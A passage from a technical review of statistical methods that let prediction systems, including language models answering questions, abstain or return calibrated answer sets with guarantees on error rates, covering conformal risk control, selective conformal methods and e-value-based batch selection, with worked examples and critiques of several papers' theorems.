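When bets adapt to past losses, the result depends on the order of the cases. Kotte computes the final wealth under 22 orders fixed in advance, 20 of them random, and uses the smallest. The test stays valid because the smallest wealth can reach 1/δ only if the wealth under a random order does too. The scan from strict to loose thresholds is unchanged. Across the paper's 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target, the betting test certified every one that empirical Bernstein certified. The final wealth under a random order is an e-value, a non-negative statistic whose expectation is at most one under the hypothesis tested. E-values can also control errors across a batch of decisions.

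### What an average guarantee can promise

An average guarantee on selective risk bounds the probability that the system is wrong given that it answers, where both the calibration set and the new case are random. This probability is an average over all the calibration sets that could have been drawn, with more weight on sets that lead the system to answer more often.

No rule can keep the probability that an answer is wrong below α for every model and score, unless it never answers. Suppose a model errs on half of all inputs and its confidence score is unrelated to whether it is right. Then half of the answers will be wrong at any threshold. A rule that answers after even one lucky calibration draw in a thousand therefore has a selective risk of 50%, because the draws on which it abstains contribute no answers to the average. A high-probability guarantee is still possible in this example,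 because the lucky draws count towards δ, the probability with which the guarantee is allowed to fail. An average guarantee must either allow the risk to exceed α by some amount or assume something about the score.

Angelopoulos takes the excess from the stability of the threshold. His rule is the simplest imaginable: choose the loosest threshold at which the measured error rate among accepted calibration cases is at most α. He analyses it with the loss described earlier, in which an abstention costs α. If the rule is β-stable, the expected value of this loss is at most α + β. For targets below 50%, he shows that β is at most

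2(1 − α) E[*K*] / (*n* + 1),

where *K* is the largest number of places in the confidence ranking by which the threshold moves when one case is removed. With 999 calibration cases, a target of 10% and an average *K* of 5, β is at most 0.009.

The size of *K* depends on how the measured error rate crosses the target α. With a good score, the rate crosses α quickly as the threshold loosens, and removing one case hardly moves the crossing point. With a poor score, the rate may stay close to α over hundreds of positions in the ranking, and a single case can then determine whether the system stops near the top or near the bottom. Angelopoulos bounds the average *K* by the expected number of positions at which the measured rate lies in a narrow band just above α.

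A small β does not always mean a small excess in selective risk. If the expected loss is at most α + β, the marginal risk is at most α times the answer rate, plus β. Dividing by the answer rate gives

selective risk ≤ α + β ÷ answer rate.

Angelopoulos's corollary for selective classification gives the excess as β, without dividing by the answer rate. The difference is slight for a system that answers most inputs, but at an answer rate of 5% the excess is 20 times β. Dividing by the answer rate is also how the theory accommodates the uninformative score, where that rate can be tiny.

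He tested the rule on ImageNet with ResNet-152, an image classifier, using 1,000 calibration images and a target accuracy of 90% among answered images. The estimate of β was 0.006, so the error rate among answered images could exceed the 10% target by up to 1.2 percentage points if the system answers half of the images. Over 100 resamplings, accuracy was just below 90% without correction and slightly above it when he lowered the risk target by β. *Learn then Test*, with δ at 0.1, was much more conservative, and its results varied more between samples. Some of that conservatism is intended, because the method must meet the target for at least 90% of calibration sets, not just on average across them.

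Aldirawi and colleagues' bound for a finite list of settings applies to the same loss, since abstaining on everything has a risk of exactly α, although they do not study selective classification. With 200 thresholds, the expected loss exceeds the target by at most 6.1 percentage points for 1,000 independent calibration cases and 1.9 points for 10,000. The excess in selective risk is again this excess divided by the answer rate. A system that answers half of its inputs after calibration on 10,000 cases could therefore have a selective risk of up to 13.8% against a target of 10%.

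This is far looser than the ImageNet estimate suggests, but it holds for any score and needs no estimate of β. Two of the improvements from Aldirawi and colleagues do not apply here. Their sharper bound requires a loss that changes gradually, but this loss jumps when the threshold crosses an input's score. Their exact guarantee for lowering the target in advance also does not hold, because full abstention cannot meet a target below α.

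### Uses in question answering

*LEC* (Wang, Aniri and colleagues, 2025) aims for an average guarantee with no excess. On the calibration set, it chooses the loosest threshold at which the number of wrong answers accepted plus one is at most α times the total number accepted. With 500 accepted answers and a target α of 10%, this allows 49 errors, compared with about 40 for Clopper–Pearson. Ordinary conformal risk control applied to Angelopoulos's loss gives almost the same rule, but adds 1 − α to the errors instead of 1.

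Exchangeability alone does not always keep the selective risk at or below α, contrary to the LEC theorem. The proof treats the new case as interchangeable with the calibration cases that determined the threshold, a step that ordinary conformal risk control avoids by relying on monotonicity. The uninformative score is a counterexample. Under the LEC rule with a target of 10%, the model starts answering if its ten most confident calibration answers are all correct. For a model that errs half the time, this happens in about one calibration set in 1,000, and half of its answers are then wrong.

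In the experiments, however, the calibration sets had thousands of questions and the scores were informative. Angelopoulos's theory predicts a small excess under these conditions. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, OpenChat-3.5 had an average selective error rate of 4.97% over 500 random splits, for a target of 5%. On TriviaQA, a set of open-ended trivia questions, Wang and colleagues compared the share of the model's correct answers that each method accepted.

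| Model and target | LEC | Clopper–Pearson | Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, 10% | 60% | 52% | 39% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, 5% | 72% | 62% | no threshold passed |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B, 5% | 99.96% | 99% | 95% |

The Clopper–Pearson column represents COIN's approach. Its figures are lower because it aims at a stricter guarantee. For Qwen2.5-3B, its average error rate was 8.8%, against 9.9% for LEC, and that margin protects a designer who calibrates only once.

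LEC also handles a pair of models in which the second receives the inputs that the first declines. Calibrating the two thresholds separately did not keep the combined error rate within the target, because the second model gets only inputs the first declined, while its own calibration would also cover easy ones. Wang and colleagues therefore choose both thresholds together, counting the errors of the whole system. On CommonsenseQA with a 5% target, Qwen2.5-3B alone answered 20.3% of questions, LLaMA-3.1-8B alone answered about 33%, and the pair answered 33.9%. The pair answered barely more than the larger model alone, and its main benefit was that the smaller model supplied just over half of the pair's answers.

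A third method, *SAFER* (Wang, Fan and Wang, 2025), returns a set of candidate answers to each question and limits a different risk, the probability that the set contains no correct answer. A set with one right answer and four wrong ones counts as a success, so the guarantee does not limit how many of the answers shown are wrong.

SAFER works in two stages. The first finds how many answers the model must sample per question for the Clopper–Pearson bound on the miss rate to fall to a limit α. This search needs no correction for multiple tests, because more samples can never remove a correct answer. If the maximum number of samples is not enough, the system abstains altogether. The second stage removes doubtful candidates, using conformal risk control to keep the probability of discarding every correct candidate at or below a second limit β (unrelated to Angelopoulos's stability). It is calibrated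 on the questions for which sampling found a correct answer. Together, the two stages should miss with probability at most α + β − αβ.

On TriviaQA, limits of 5% and 10% give a combined limit of 14.5%, and the average miss rates of five models ranged from 12.5% to 13.8%. Filtering reduced the average set for LLaMA-3.1-8B from 7.9 answers to 5.5. An earlier method, TRON, ignored questions that the model could not answer within the sampling limit. With OpenChat-3.5, TRON's miss rate was above 6%, compared with a target of 3%.

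SAFER formally states that the combined limit holds with probability at least 95% (δ = 0.05), but only its sampling stage has a high-probability guarantee. The filtering stage uses conformal risk control, whose guarantee holds only on average.

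## Can a system choose what to answer and also return a calibrated set of answers?

A model can express uncertainty by abstaining or by returning several candidate labels instead of one. Conformal sets for hard inputs may include nearly every label, which makes them of little use, while a system limited to one label or none has to abstain even when it has narrowed the answer to two. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Xu, Guo and Wei, 2026) combines the two approaches. Its system abstains on its least confident predictions and returns a set of labels for the remaining inputs. The designer specifies a minimum answer rate ξ and a maximum selective risk α, and aims for the smallest sets that satisfy both.

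The system accepts an input when the confidence score is at least 1 − λ₁, then returns the set of labels whose predicted probability is at least 1 − λ₂. The loss can be any function with values between 0 and 1 that never increases as the set grows. The simplest is miscoverage, which is 1 when the set omits the true label and 0 otherwise.

With a single threshold, the selective risk can rise or fall as the threshold tightens. Here λ₁ alone determines which inputs get an answer, and it depends only on confidence scores and the required answer rate. With that group of inputs fixed, raising λ₂ can only lower its losses. Ordinary conformal risk control can therefore set λ₂ from the accepted calibration cases, if they are exchangeable with an accepted new case.

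### Why selection can break exchangeability

Conformal sets that are valid over all inputs can miss the true label much more often on selected inputs. *Confidence on the Focal* (Jin and Ren, 2024) cites a drug-discovery dataset on which the sets had a nominal miss rate of 1%, but more than 30% of the sets containing only the label "active" were wrong. Calibrating only on selected cases may not fix this, because the selection process can make those cases differ from a selected new case.

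Suppose there are three calibration cases, and the system accepts a new input if its confidence is at least as high as that of the second most confident case. The accepted group then consists of the new input and the top two calibration cases. The new input is never the least confident of the three, because its confidence must be at least as high as that of the second calibration case. If the three were exchangeable, the new input would be the least confident a third of the time.

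Now suppose the system ranks all four cases together and accepts the top three. If the new input is among them, it is equally likely to hold any of the three places. This selection rule is symmetric, meaning that reordering the cases doesn't change which ones it selects. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove in their textbook that the selected cases remain exchangeable under any symmetric rule, and Xu and colleagues rely on the same lemma. The proof takes the selected group as given and shuffles its members. The rule would still select the same group, and the shuffled data are as likely as the original, so each member is equally likely to be the new case.

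Symmetry between calibration and new cases is sufficient but not necessary. Jin and Ren allow any selection rule that ignores the order of the calibration cases. For each calibration case, they check whether swapping it with the new case would have led to the same selection, and they calibrate only on the cases that pass. In the first example above, this removes the calibration case at the cut-off, and the remaining case is exchangeable with the new one.

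When inputs arrive one at a time and the selection rule depends on earlier inputs, symmetry is easy to lose. *Online Selective Conformal Prediction* (2025) shows that a recently proposed way of choosing calibration cases in this setting lacks this symmetry, and gives alternatives that preserve exchangeability. *Online Selective Conformal Prediction with Asymmetric Rules* (2026) does not require symmetry. It compares the actual order of the observed cases with random reorderings, taking the selection event into account. The prediction sets then have valid coverage among selected inputs for any selection rule, even with few reorderings.

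### SCRC-T: ranking the new input with the calibration cases

SCRC-T, the first of Xu and colleagues' two methods, uses the symmetric approach. It ranks the new input together with the *n* calibration cases and accepts the most confident fraction ξ of the pool. If the new input is accepted, the method runs conformal risk control on the accepted calibration cases to choose λ₂. The theorem states that the answer rate is at least ξ and the selective risk at most α, both on average over calibration draws.

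With 999 calibration cases and a required answer rate of 70%, the system accepts the top 700 of 1,000 cases, counting the new input. If the new input is accepted, the other 699 accepted cases are calibration cases. Under conformal risk control with a 10% target, the losses on those 699 may total at most 700 × 0.1 − 1 = 69.

Xu and colleagues recompute the thresholds for every new input, and they give the computation this requires as their reason for a second method. For this basic rule, the recomputation is unnecessary if the confidence scores have no ties. The system always accepts a new input exactly when its confidence score is higher than that of the calibration case ranked 700th. The other accepted cases are then always the 699 calibration cases with the highest scores, so λ₂ doesn't change either. The designer can compute both cut-offs once and keep the exact average guarantee.

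The rule for λ₂ contains an error, which remains in the April 2026 version. With *m* accepted calibration cases, conformal risk control allows a total loss of (*m* + 1)α − 1. Xu and colleagues round the first term up and allow

⌈(*m* + 1)α⌉ − 1.

With *m* = 9 accepted cases, a 15% target and miscoverage loss, the correct limit is 0.5, so the sets may not miss any of the nine true labels. The rounded limit is 1, which permits one miss. The set for the new input then omits the true label whenever the new case is one of the two worst-fitting of the ten (the nine plus itself), so the risk is 20%, above the target. Rounding adds less than 1/(*m* + 1) to the risk, so the error hardly matters with thousands of accepted cases, but it makes the theorem false as stated, and removing the rounding corrects it.

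Xu and colleagues also describe a search for smaller sets, which the theorem does not cover. The search starts from the basic value of λ₁ and tries looser ones, which accept more inputs. It computes λ₂ for each and keeps the pair with the smallest average set on the calibration data. This choice uses the calibration labels but not the new case's label, so it is not symmetric. The search may favour a value of λ₁ at which the accepted calibration cases had low losses by chance, since low losses permit smaller sets. The researchers bound how far the average set size can be from the best available, but this bound does not limit the risk.

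### SCRC-I: thresholds computed once

The second method, SCRC-I, finds λ₁ from the calibration cases alone. It then applies conformal risk control to all *n* calibration cases, counting an abstention as zero loss. This controls the marginal risk. To turn it into a limit on selective risk, the method aims for a marginal risk of α times a cautious estimate of the answer rate, which is the answer rate on the calibration set minus

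√(ln(2/δ) / (2*n*)).

With 10,000 calibration cases, a 70% answer rate and δ = 0.1, this margin is 1.2 percentage points, so the cautious estimate is 68.8%. For a target of 10%, the losses of the accepted cases can total at most 687, or 9.8% of the 7,000 accepted. Using the cautious estimate therefore lowers the selective risk by only about 0.2 percentage points.

The proof by Xu and colleagues doesn't establish their claim that the selective risk is at most α with probability at least 1 − δ over calibration draws. The margin protects against overestimating the answer rate, but conformal risk control still limits the loss only on average over calibration sets. In the example, with miscoverage loss and no ties, the selective risk would have a mean of 9.8% and a standard deviation of about 0.36 percentage points across calibration sets. It would exceed 10% for about 31% of calibration sets,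 while the claim allows this for at most 10% of them.

A designer who needs a high-probability guarantee can fix λ₁ from the confidence scores and then test values of λ₂ on the accepted cases, starting with the value that produces the largest sets and moving toward smaller ones. For miscoverage loss, the Clopper–Pearson test and the stop-at-first-failure scan described earlier both apply.

### Results on photographs and retinal scans

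Xu and colleagues tested both methods on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and on retinal images that clinicians had graded from 0 to 4 for diabetic eye disease. They used ResNet classifiers and repeated each experiment 100 times. For the retinal images, the loss accounted for the order of the grades. Both methods met the required answer rate and the risk target throughout, and their results were nearly identical.

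The following figures are for SCRC-I, with a required answer rate of 70% and a target risk of 0.1.

| Dataset | δ | Selective risk | Mean labels per set |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | 0.0954 | 2.460 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.10 | 0.0964 | 2.446 |
| Retinal images | 0.01 | 0.0931 | 2.569 |
| Retinal images | 0.10 | 0.0937 | 2.566 |

The CIFAR-10 risks are close to the 0.098 that the rule permits with 10,000 calibration images. They are averages over repeated runs, so they can't show whether the high-probability claim holds.

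Accepted inputs had much smaller sets than rejected ones, and the sets grew as the required answer rate rose. Accepting inputs at random produced no such pattern, so the confidence scores identified easier cases. The sets were still large. A single label per image would have met the target if the CIFAR-10 classifier's first choice had been right on 90% of accepted images, so an average of about 2.5 labels suggests that the classifier was weak. On the retinal images, the average set covered half of the five-point scale even after the system had abstained on up to 30% of patients.

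The choice of confidence score affected set size but not validity. The entropy of the predicted probabilities and an "energy" score computed from the network's raw outputs gave the smallest sets, while the gap between the top two probabilities gave the largest. For numerical outputs, *Selective Prediction Intervals* (2026) trains the selection score jointly with the predictions, but leaves conformal calibration on the accepted cases to later work.

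### Certifying both thresholds after a search

The search for smaller sets raised the problem of choosing both thresholds after seeing the losses. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Yu and Liu, 2026) solves this problem for a finite list of threshold pairs. Its guarantee holds with high probability and does not require a monotone loss. The guarantee covers the selective risk, the answer rate and the utility, which is the average value gained from answers minus the penalty for abstentions.

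The designer first fixes the model, the score, the list of pairs and the targets without using the certification data, which must be independent draws. The procedure then computes three bounds for each pair:

1. **Risk.** Each case contributes *Z* = *A*(*L* − α), which is zero when the system abstains. The expected value of *Z* is the answer rate times the difference between the selective risk and α, so it is at most zero exactly when the selective risk is within the target. The pair passes if an empirical Bernstein upper bound on this expected value is at most zero.
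2. **Answer rate.** A Clopper–Pearson lower bound on the answer rate must reach a chosen minimum.
3. **Utility.** Another empirical Bernstein bound gives a lower limit on the utility.

Among the pairs that pass the first two tests, the procedure deploys the one with the highest lower bound on utility. If none passes, it deploys nothing. Yu and Liu divide δ among all the pairs and bounds, so all the bounds hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. The designer may therefore choose any passing pair.

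Suppose there are 33,000 certification cases, 35 pairs, a 5% target and δ = 0.05. One pair answers 10% of inputs and errs on 2% of those. The average of *Z* is 0.1 × (0.02 − 0.05) = −0.0030. The Bernstein bound adds 0.0019, so the pair passes. A Hoeffding bound, which uses only the range of *Z*, adds 0.0105, so the pair fails. The Bernstein bound adds less because it uses the variance of *Z*, which is small when the system seldom answers, since *Z* is zero for every abstention. As the minimum answer rate π falls, the Hoeffding margin on selective risk grows in proportion to 1/π, and the main term of the Bernstein margin in proportion to 1/√π.

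### Where the certificate helps

Yu and Liu's ImageNet experiment used the numbers in this example and required an answer rate of at least 1%. They compared their certificate with two Hoeffding methods. The simpler one divides its margin by the minimum answer rate, which gives 1.05 here. No loss can exceed 1, so this method could not certify anything, and beating it is weak evidence of progress. The stronger one divides the margin by a lower bound on each pair's actual answer rate.

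| Model | Highest certified answer rate | Pairs certified by Yu and Liu | Pairs certified by stronger Hoeffding method |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 27.5% | 21 of 35 | 7 of 35 |
| ResNet-101 | 80.5% | 33 of 35 | 27 of 35 |
| ResNet-152 | 82.9% | 33 of 35 | 27 of 35 |

For each model, the stronger Hoeffding method and the new certificate had the same highest certified answer rate. The new certificate certified more pairs, with most of the additional ones at low answer rates, and gave tighter limits on risk. At the highest certified answer rate for ResNet-50, it limited the selective risk to 0.5%, compared with 4.1% for the stronger Hoeffding method.

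The clearest gain was on COCO, where the model labels every pixel of a photograph and the loss is the share of pixels it gets wrong. With 4,000 certification images, and the target risk, minimum answer rate and δ all set to 10%, the procedure found a valid pair on 29 of 30 random splits. The median certified answer rate was 22.1%, while the Hoeffding methods certified nothing on any split. Among accepted images, the share of wrong pixels had a variance of only about 0.006, which makes a bound that uses the variance tighter.

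### Where it does not

On ADE20K, another image-labelling dataset, the Hoeffding method did better by 4.3 percentage points with one model and 10.7 with another. Yu and Liu had only 1,500 certification images for this dataset and used a loss of 0 or 1, which varied much more. With so few images, the Bernstein bound's extra term for estimating the variance outweighed the benefit.

Certifying three quantities together also loosens the bound on selective risk. On ImageNet, a Bernstein bound applied only to accepted cases, with δ divided among the pairs, gave margins about a third narrower than the joint certificate's. A betting method was usually tighter when the system accepted many cases and looser when it accepted few. A designer who needs to bound only selective risk may therefore do better with one of these simpler methods.

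The utility guarantee has three parts, and the third guaranteed nothing in the main experiments. The first is a lower limit on utility, which had a median of 0.199 on COCO. The second compares the deployed pair with the best certified pair, and on COCO the deployed pair was within 0.062 of it. In the third, Yu and Liu compare the deployed pair with the best pair on the list whose true risk is below the target by a set margin. On COCO this margin was 0.71 and the target was 0.10, so no pair could qualify. At least one pair did qualify on artificial data with a target of 0.30.

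This comparison is the only part of the theorem that requires the minimum sample size, which is 2,712 cases in the ADE20K setting. Yu and Liu treat the ADE20K results as outside their guarantee because of this requirement. However, their proof that a certified pair meets the limits on risk and answer rate doesn't use it, so those two limits also hold for 1,500 independent cases.

The definition of utility causes a further problem for systems that return sets, because the value of an answer depends on the input and the true label but not on the size of the set. A set of fifty labels is worth as much as a set of one, and answering more inputs never lowers the utility. Yu and Liu note that the highest answer rate on ImageNet came from a pair that answers every input with wide sets. The designer can correct this by making the value fall as the set grows. The proof still works as long as the value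 stays within known limits, and the procedure would then search for small sets with the guarantee that SCRC's own search lacks.

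## How can a batch of decisions be controlled when losses are continuous?

A drug company that screens a library of molecules decides on thousands of them at once, and it wants to know how much of the laboratory work on the molecules it pursues will be wasted. The earlier methods set a threshold for the next case. Here the inputs of the whole batch are available before any decision, which allows a guarantee on the average loss per accepted case in the batch instead. Conformal selection provides this guarantee for decisions that are either right or wrong. Bai and Jin's SCoRE (Selective Conformal Risk control with E-values) extends it to losses anywhere between 0 and 1.

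### Conformal selection for right-or-wrong decisions

Jin and Candès (2022), in *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values*, treat each decision as a test of the hypothesis that the new case is bad, for example that a molecule is inactive or that a model's answer is wrong. Accepting the case means rejecting this hypothesis. Unlike a hypothesis in ordinary statistics, this one concerns a random outcome that nobody has observed yet, so it may be true of one case in the batch and false of the next.

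The evidence against it is a conformal p-value. With the score that Jin and Candès recommend for binary outcomes, and leaving aside ties, it is

*p* = (1 + number of bad calibration cases with a lower risk score than the new case) / (*n* + 1).

A small *p* means that few bad calibration cases looked as safe as the new one. In the example with 19 calibration questions, a new question that ranks above every known error has a p-value of 1/20, and one that ranks between the first and second errors has a p-value of 2/20. Conformal risk control accepts a single case when *p* ≤ α.

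These p-values are unusual because the probability of *p* ≤ *t* among bad cases can exceed *t*, although the probability that a case is bad and has *p* ≤ *t* is at most *t*. Jin and Candès give an example in which more than 9% of bad cases have a p-value of at most 5%.

For a batch of *m* cases, the method passes the p-values to the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard way to test many hypotheses. The procedure finds the largest *k* for which the *k*th smallest p-value is at most α*k*/*m*, and accepts the *k* cases with the smallest p-values. If the system accepted every case with *p* ≤ *t*, it would accept at most *mt* bad cases on average. Dividing *mt* by the number accepted, *k*, gives an estimate of the share of accepted cases that are bad. The procedure accepts as many cases as it can while keeping this estimate at or below α.

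Suppose four new questions have p-values of 0.05, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.35, and the target is 20%. Accepting the first three gives an estimate of 4 × 0.10 / 3, or 13%. Accepting all four gives 35%, so the procedure accepts three.

This estimate is only a heuristic, because *k* depends on the same data. Jin and Candès prove that the procedure still keeps the false discovery rate at or below α. The false discovery rate is the expected share of bad cases among those accepted, where the share counts as zero if the system accepts nothing.

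They tested the method on 41,127 compounds screened for activity against HIV, of which about 3% were active. When they selected the compounds whose ordinary 90% prediction set contained only the label "active", about 80% of the selected compounds were inactive. Conformal selection kept this share just under each target. The figures below are averages over 100 random splits, each with about 8,200 test compounds.

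| Target | False discovery rate | Compounds accepted | Share of active compounds found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.6% | 26.5 | 7.9% |
| 20% | 19.6% | 64.2 | 17.4% |
| 50% | 49.5% | 240 | 41.0% |

The stricter lists are reliable but miss most of the active compounds. Jin and Candès used a small network trained for only three passes over the data and suggest that a better model might find more.

### Why graded losses call for e-values

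Counting errors makes less sense when some errors are worse than others, as Jin and Candès acknowledge. A failed molecule that is hard to synthesise wastes more money than one that is easy to make.

One workaround is to call a case bad when its loss exceeds some limit, such as 0.2. But with a false discovery rate of 10%, the average loss can still be 0.28 if a tenth of the accepted cases have a loss of 1 and the rest have a loss of 0.2. Setting the limit at zero avoids this, but it treats a trivial slip in a radiology report as a complete failure.

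The p-value is hard to adapt to continuous losses because it controls the probability of an event. When the loss is 0 or 1, the expected loss from accepting a case is the probability that the case is bad and the system accepts it. When the loss is continuous, the expected loss also depends on the size of each loss. E-values suit this problem better because they are defined using an expectation.

Let *L* again be the loss of a new case, and let *W* be a non-negative statistic computed without knowing *L*. Bai and Jin call *W* a risk-adjusted e-value if

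E[*L* · *W*] ≤ 1.

A large *W* is evidence that the loss *L* is small, since *L* and *W* cannot often be large together. If *L* is 1 when a fixed hypothesis is true and 0 when it is false, *W* is an e-value in the usual sense.

Such a statistic controls the marginal risk if the system accepts (*A* = 1) when *W* ≥ 1/α and abstains (*A* = 0) otherwise. Under this rule, *A* never exceeds α*W*, so the expected value of *L* · *A* is at most α E[*L* · *W*], which is at most α.

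### How exchangeability supplies the e-value

Suppose for a moment that the new case's loss is known. Pool it with the *n* calibration cases, choose a score cut-off by a rule that ignores their order, and add up the losses of all cases that fall within the cut-off. Each case is equally likely to be the new one, and the cases' shares of this total add up to 1. The new case's expected share is therefore 1/(*n* + 1), or zero if the total is zero. It follows that

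*W* = (*n* + 1) · *A* / (total loss within the cut-off)

is a risk-adjusted e-value, where *A* = 1 if the new case falls within the cut-off.

In practice the true loss is unknown, so Bai and Jin calculate *W* for every possible loss between 0 and 1 and keep the smallest value. The true loss is one of these possibilities, so this value cannot exceed the *W* that the true loss would give.

Many cut-off rules would be valid. Bai and Jin take the loosest cut-off at which the total loss, divided by *n* + 1, is at most α. In the example with 19 questions and a 10% target, a new question that ranks above the second known error gets *W* = 20/2 = 10, exactly the 1/α needed for acceptance, and one that ranks below it gets *W* = 0. An e-value far above 1/α would waste part of the risk budget, because the inequality *A* ≤ α*W* would be loose.

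The resulting marginal rule is the accept rule of conformal risk control, so for a single decision the e-value only provides a new derivation. The e-value is more useful for many decisions.

### Combining the evidence across a batch

*False discovery rate control with e-values* (Wang and Ramdas, 2020) adapts the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to e-values. The adapted procedure, e-BH, finds the largest *k* for which the *k*th largest e-value is at least *m*/(α*k*), and accepts the *k* cases with the largest e-values.

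Take four cases with e-values of 12, 11, 7 and 1 and a target of 20%. The required value is 4/(0.2*k*), or 20/*k*.

| *k* | *k*th largest e-value | Required value | Large enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 20 | No |
| 2 | 11 | 10 | Yes |
| 3 | 7 | 6.67 | Yes |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | No |

The largest *k* that passes is 3, so the system accepts the first three cases. The top-ranked case would not have passed alone. If the third e-value were 6 instead of 7, the system would accept only two cases, even though 6 is above the marginal rule's threshold of 1/α = 5.

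Bai and Jin's proof is almost as short as the one for marginal risk. If the system accepts *k* cases, each has *W* ≥ *m*/(α*k*), so its loss divided by *k* is at most (α/*m*) · *L* · *W*. The average loss of the accepted cases is therefore at most α/*m* times the sum of *L* · *W* over all *m* cases in the batch. Each product has an expected value of at most 1, so the expected average loss is at most α.

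This argument does not assume that the e-values are independent, which matters because they all depend on the same calibration cases. Wang and Ramdas point out that e-BH is Benjamini–Hochberg applied to the reciprocals of the e-values. With ordinary p-values, however, Benjamini–Hochberg needs a correction when the dependence between them is arbitrary. Jin and Candès did not need the correction because conformal p-values have a benign form of dependence. For ordinary e-values, *Elementary proofs of several results on false discovery rate* (2022) gives a slightly stronger bound, α times the share of hypotheses that are true. In exchange for robustness to dependence, a method based on e-values usually loses some power, and a test based on a p-value will often detect more when the p-value's assumptions hold.

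### Batch deployment risk and selective risk

The e-BH guarantee limits the **batch deployment risk**,

E[total loss of accepted cases / number accepted],

where a batch with no accepted cases counts as zero. Bai and Jin describe this as selective risk control, but it can differ from the selective risk defined earlier. The selective risk divides the expected total loss by the expected number of accepted cases, so batches with many accepted cases carry more weight.

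Suppose the system accepts 90 cases per batch in half of all batches, with an average loss of 15%, and 10 cases per batch in the other half, with an average loss of 5%. The batch deployment risk is 10%, but the selective risk is 14% because 90% of accepted cases come from the worse batches.

Counting empty batches as zero matters even more. In the earlier example of an uninformative score, the system answers after only one calibration draw in a thousand. The selective risk is 50%, but the batch deployment risk is 0.05% because the other 999 batches in a thousand are empty. This is why SCoRE can offer an average guarantee for any score, although no rule can do so for selective risk. In a batch of one, the batch deployment risk equals the marginal risk, so the batch guarantee adds nothing for a clinic that handles patients one by one.

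The two risks converge when the calibration set and the batch are both large, provided the score is good enough for the cut-off to settle at a value that accepts a positive share of inputs. The system then accepts nearly the same share of every batch, and both risks approach the expected loss among the inputs that this cut-off accepts.

### E-values designed for a batch

The e-values that reproduce conformal risk control would work poorly with e-BH. They are close to 1/α, while e-BH requires *m*/(α*k*), which is higher unless the system accepts the whole batch. Bai and Jin therefore choose a different cut-off for batches. At each candidate cut-off they estimate the batch deployment risk as

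(accepted calibration loss + assumed loss of the new case) / (*n* + 1) ÷ share of the batch accepted.

This is the identity from the first section, marginal risk divided by answer rate, with the answer rate taken from the unlabelled batch. The cut-off is the loosest one at which the estimate is at most α. This choice of cut-off still treats the test case and the calibration cases alike, so the argument about shares of the total loss applies unchanged.

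In an example with 999 calibration cases, a batch of 100 and a target of 20%, the new case has an assumed loss of 1. The loosest passing cut-off accepts 40 batch cases, along with calibration cases whose losses total 79. The estimate is (79 + 1)/1,000 ÷ 0.4, which is exactly 20%. The e-value is 1,000/80 = 12.5, which is also the value e-BH requires to accept 40 cases.

SCoRE must use the smallest e-value over all possible losses. With an assumed loss of 0, a slightly looser cut-off might pass, accepting 42 cases with a calibration loss of 84. The e-value is then 1,000/84 = 11.9, just short of the 12.5 needed. The formula gives all 40 cases this e-value and the other 60 zero, so e-BH accepts nothing.

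Bai and Jin avoid much of this waste by boosting the e-values, which means dividing them by a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They use either one number for the whole batch or a separate one for each case, and prove that the guarantee still holds. In the example, a single common number would have a 95% chance of recovering all 40 cases. But chance may then determine whether a company pursues a group of molecules.

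The problem does not arise when the loss is simply 0 for right and 1 for wrong. A case with a loss of 0 adds nothing to E[*L* · *W*], so the designer can assume a loss of 1 throughout. SCoRE then selects exactly the same cases as conformal selection.

### Which score accepts the most valuable cases?

Both guarantees hold whatever the quality of the score, but the number and value of the accepted cases depend on it. Suppose accepting an input *x* brings an expected loss *l*(*x*) and an expected reward *r*(*x*), such as the novelty of a molecule. Bai and Jin derive the scores that maximise the total expected reward when the samples are large.

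Under a limit on marginal risk, each accepted input uses up *l*(*x*) of a fixed budget. The best score ranks inputs by

*l*(*x*) / *r*(*x*),

the loss per unit of reward, and accepts from the lowest upwards. Under a limit on batch deployment risk, safe cases again leave room for riskier ones, and the best score is

(*l*(*x*) − α) / *r*(*x*).

The optimal rule accepts every case with an expected loss below α, then uses the ratio to choose which riskier cases to accept without exceeding the risk limit.

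Suppose the target is 10%, and one molecule has an expected loss of 12% and a reward of 0.1, while a second has an expected loss of 16% and a reward of 0.6. Both scores rank the second molecule ahead of the first, although the first is safer. The second molecule's loss per unit of reward is 0.27, compared with 1.2 for the first, and its excess loss per unit of reward is 0.1, compared with 0.2. If all rewards are equal, both scores rank molecules by expected loss.

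In practice *l* and *r* are estimates. Bai and Jin trained one model to predict the loss and another to predict the reward, both on data separate from the calibration set.

### Experiments on molecules, hospital stays and X-ray reports

Bai and Jin applied SCoRE to three tasks and repeated each experiment 100 times.

| Task | Loss of an accepted case | Calibration cases |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing drug candidates | Difficulty of synthesis if the molecule falls short, otherwise zero | About 270 in the main dataset |
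| Predicting the length of intensive-care stays | Squared prediction error | 1,000 |
| Writing chest X-ray reports | Weighted count of wrong findings | 100 |

For the X-ray task, a language model that takes images as input wrote the reports, and a separate program extracted 14 findings from each report and from an expert's. A mismatch counted as one error if the expert had marked the finding as present and as half an error otherwise. The batch contained 200 reports. In the drug task, Bai and Jin deliberately drew the test molecules from a different mix of molecular weights and used a reweighted version of SCoRE.

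Average marginal risk and average batch deployment risk stayed within their targets in all three tasks. In drug discovery, boosting with a common random number usually led to the most accepted molecules. For hospital stays, SCoRE accepted similar numbers with and without boosting, but boosting brought the achieved risk closer to the target. For X-ray reports, boosting slightly increased the total reward but also raised the risk.

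Ranking by loss per unit of reward made little difference in any of the tasks, probably because dividing by the reward hardly changed the order, but it raised the total reward in simulations, most clearly when the loss was a smooth version of a right-or-wrong outcome. Ranking by expected loss alone led to more accepted cases.

The simulations used 1,000 calibration cases, batches of 100 and targets from 5% to 50%. The marginal risk was close to the target throughout. The batch deployment risk was well below the target without boosting and close to it with boosting. Bai and Jin also tried thresholds based on Hoeffding's inequality, which accepted far fewer cases. With 101 candidate thresholds and δ = 0.1, the Hoeffding margin alone uses 6.2 percentage points of a 10% target. These thresholds accept fewer cases partly because they give a high-probability guarantee, which SCoRE does not offer.

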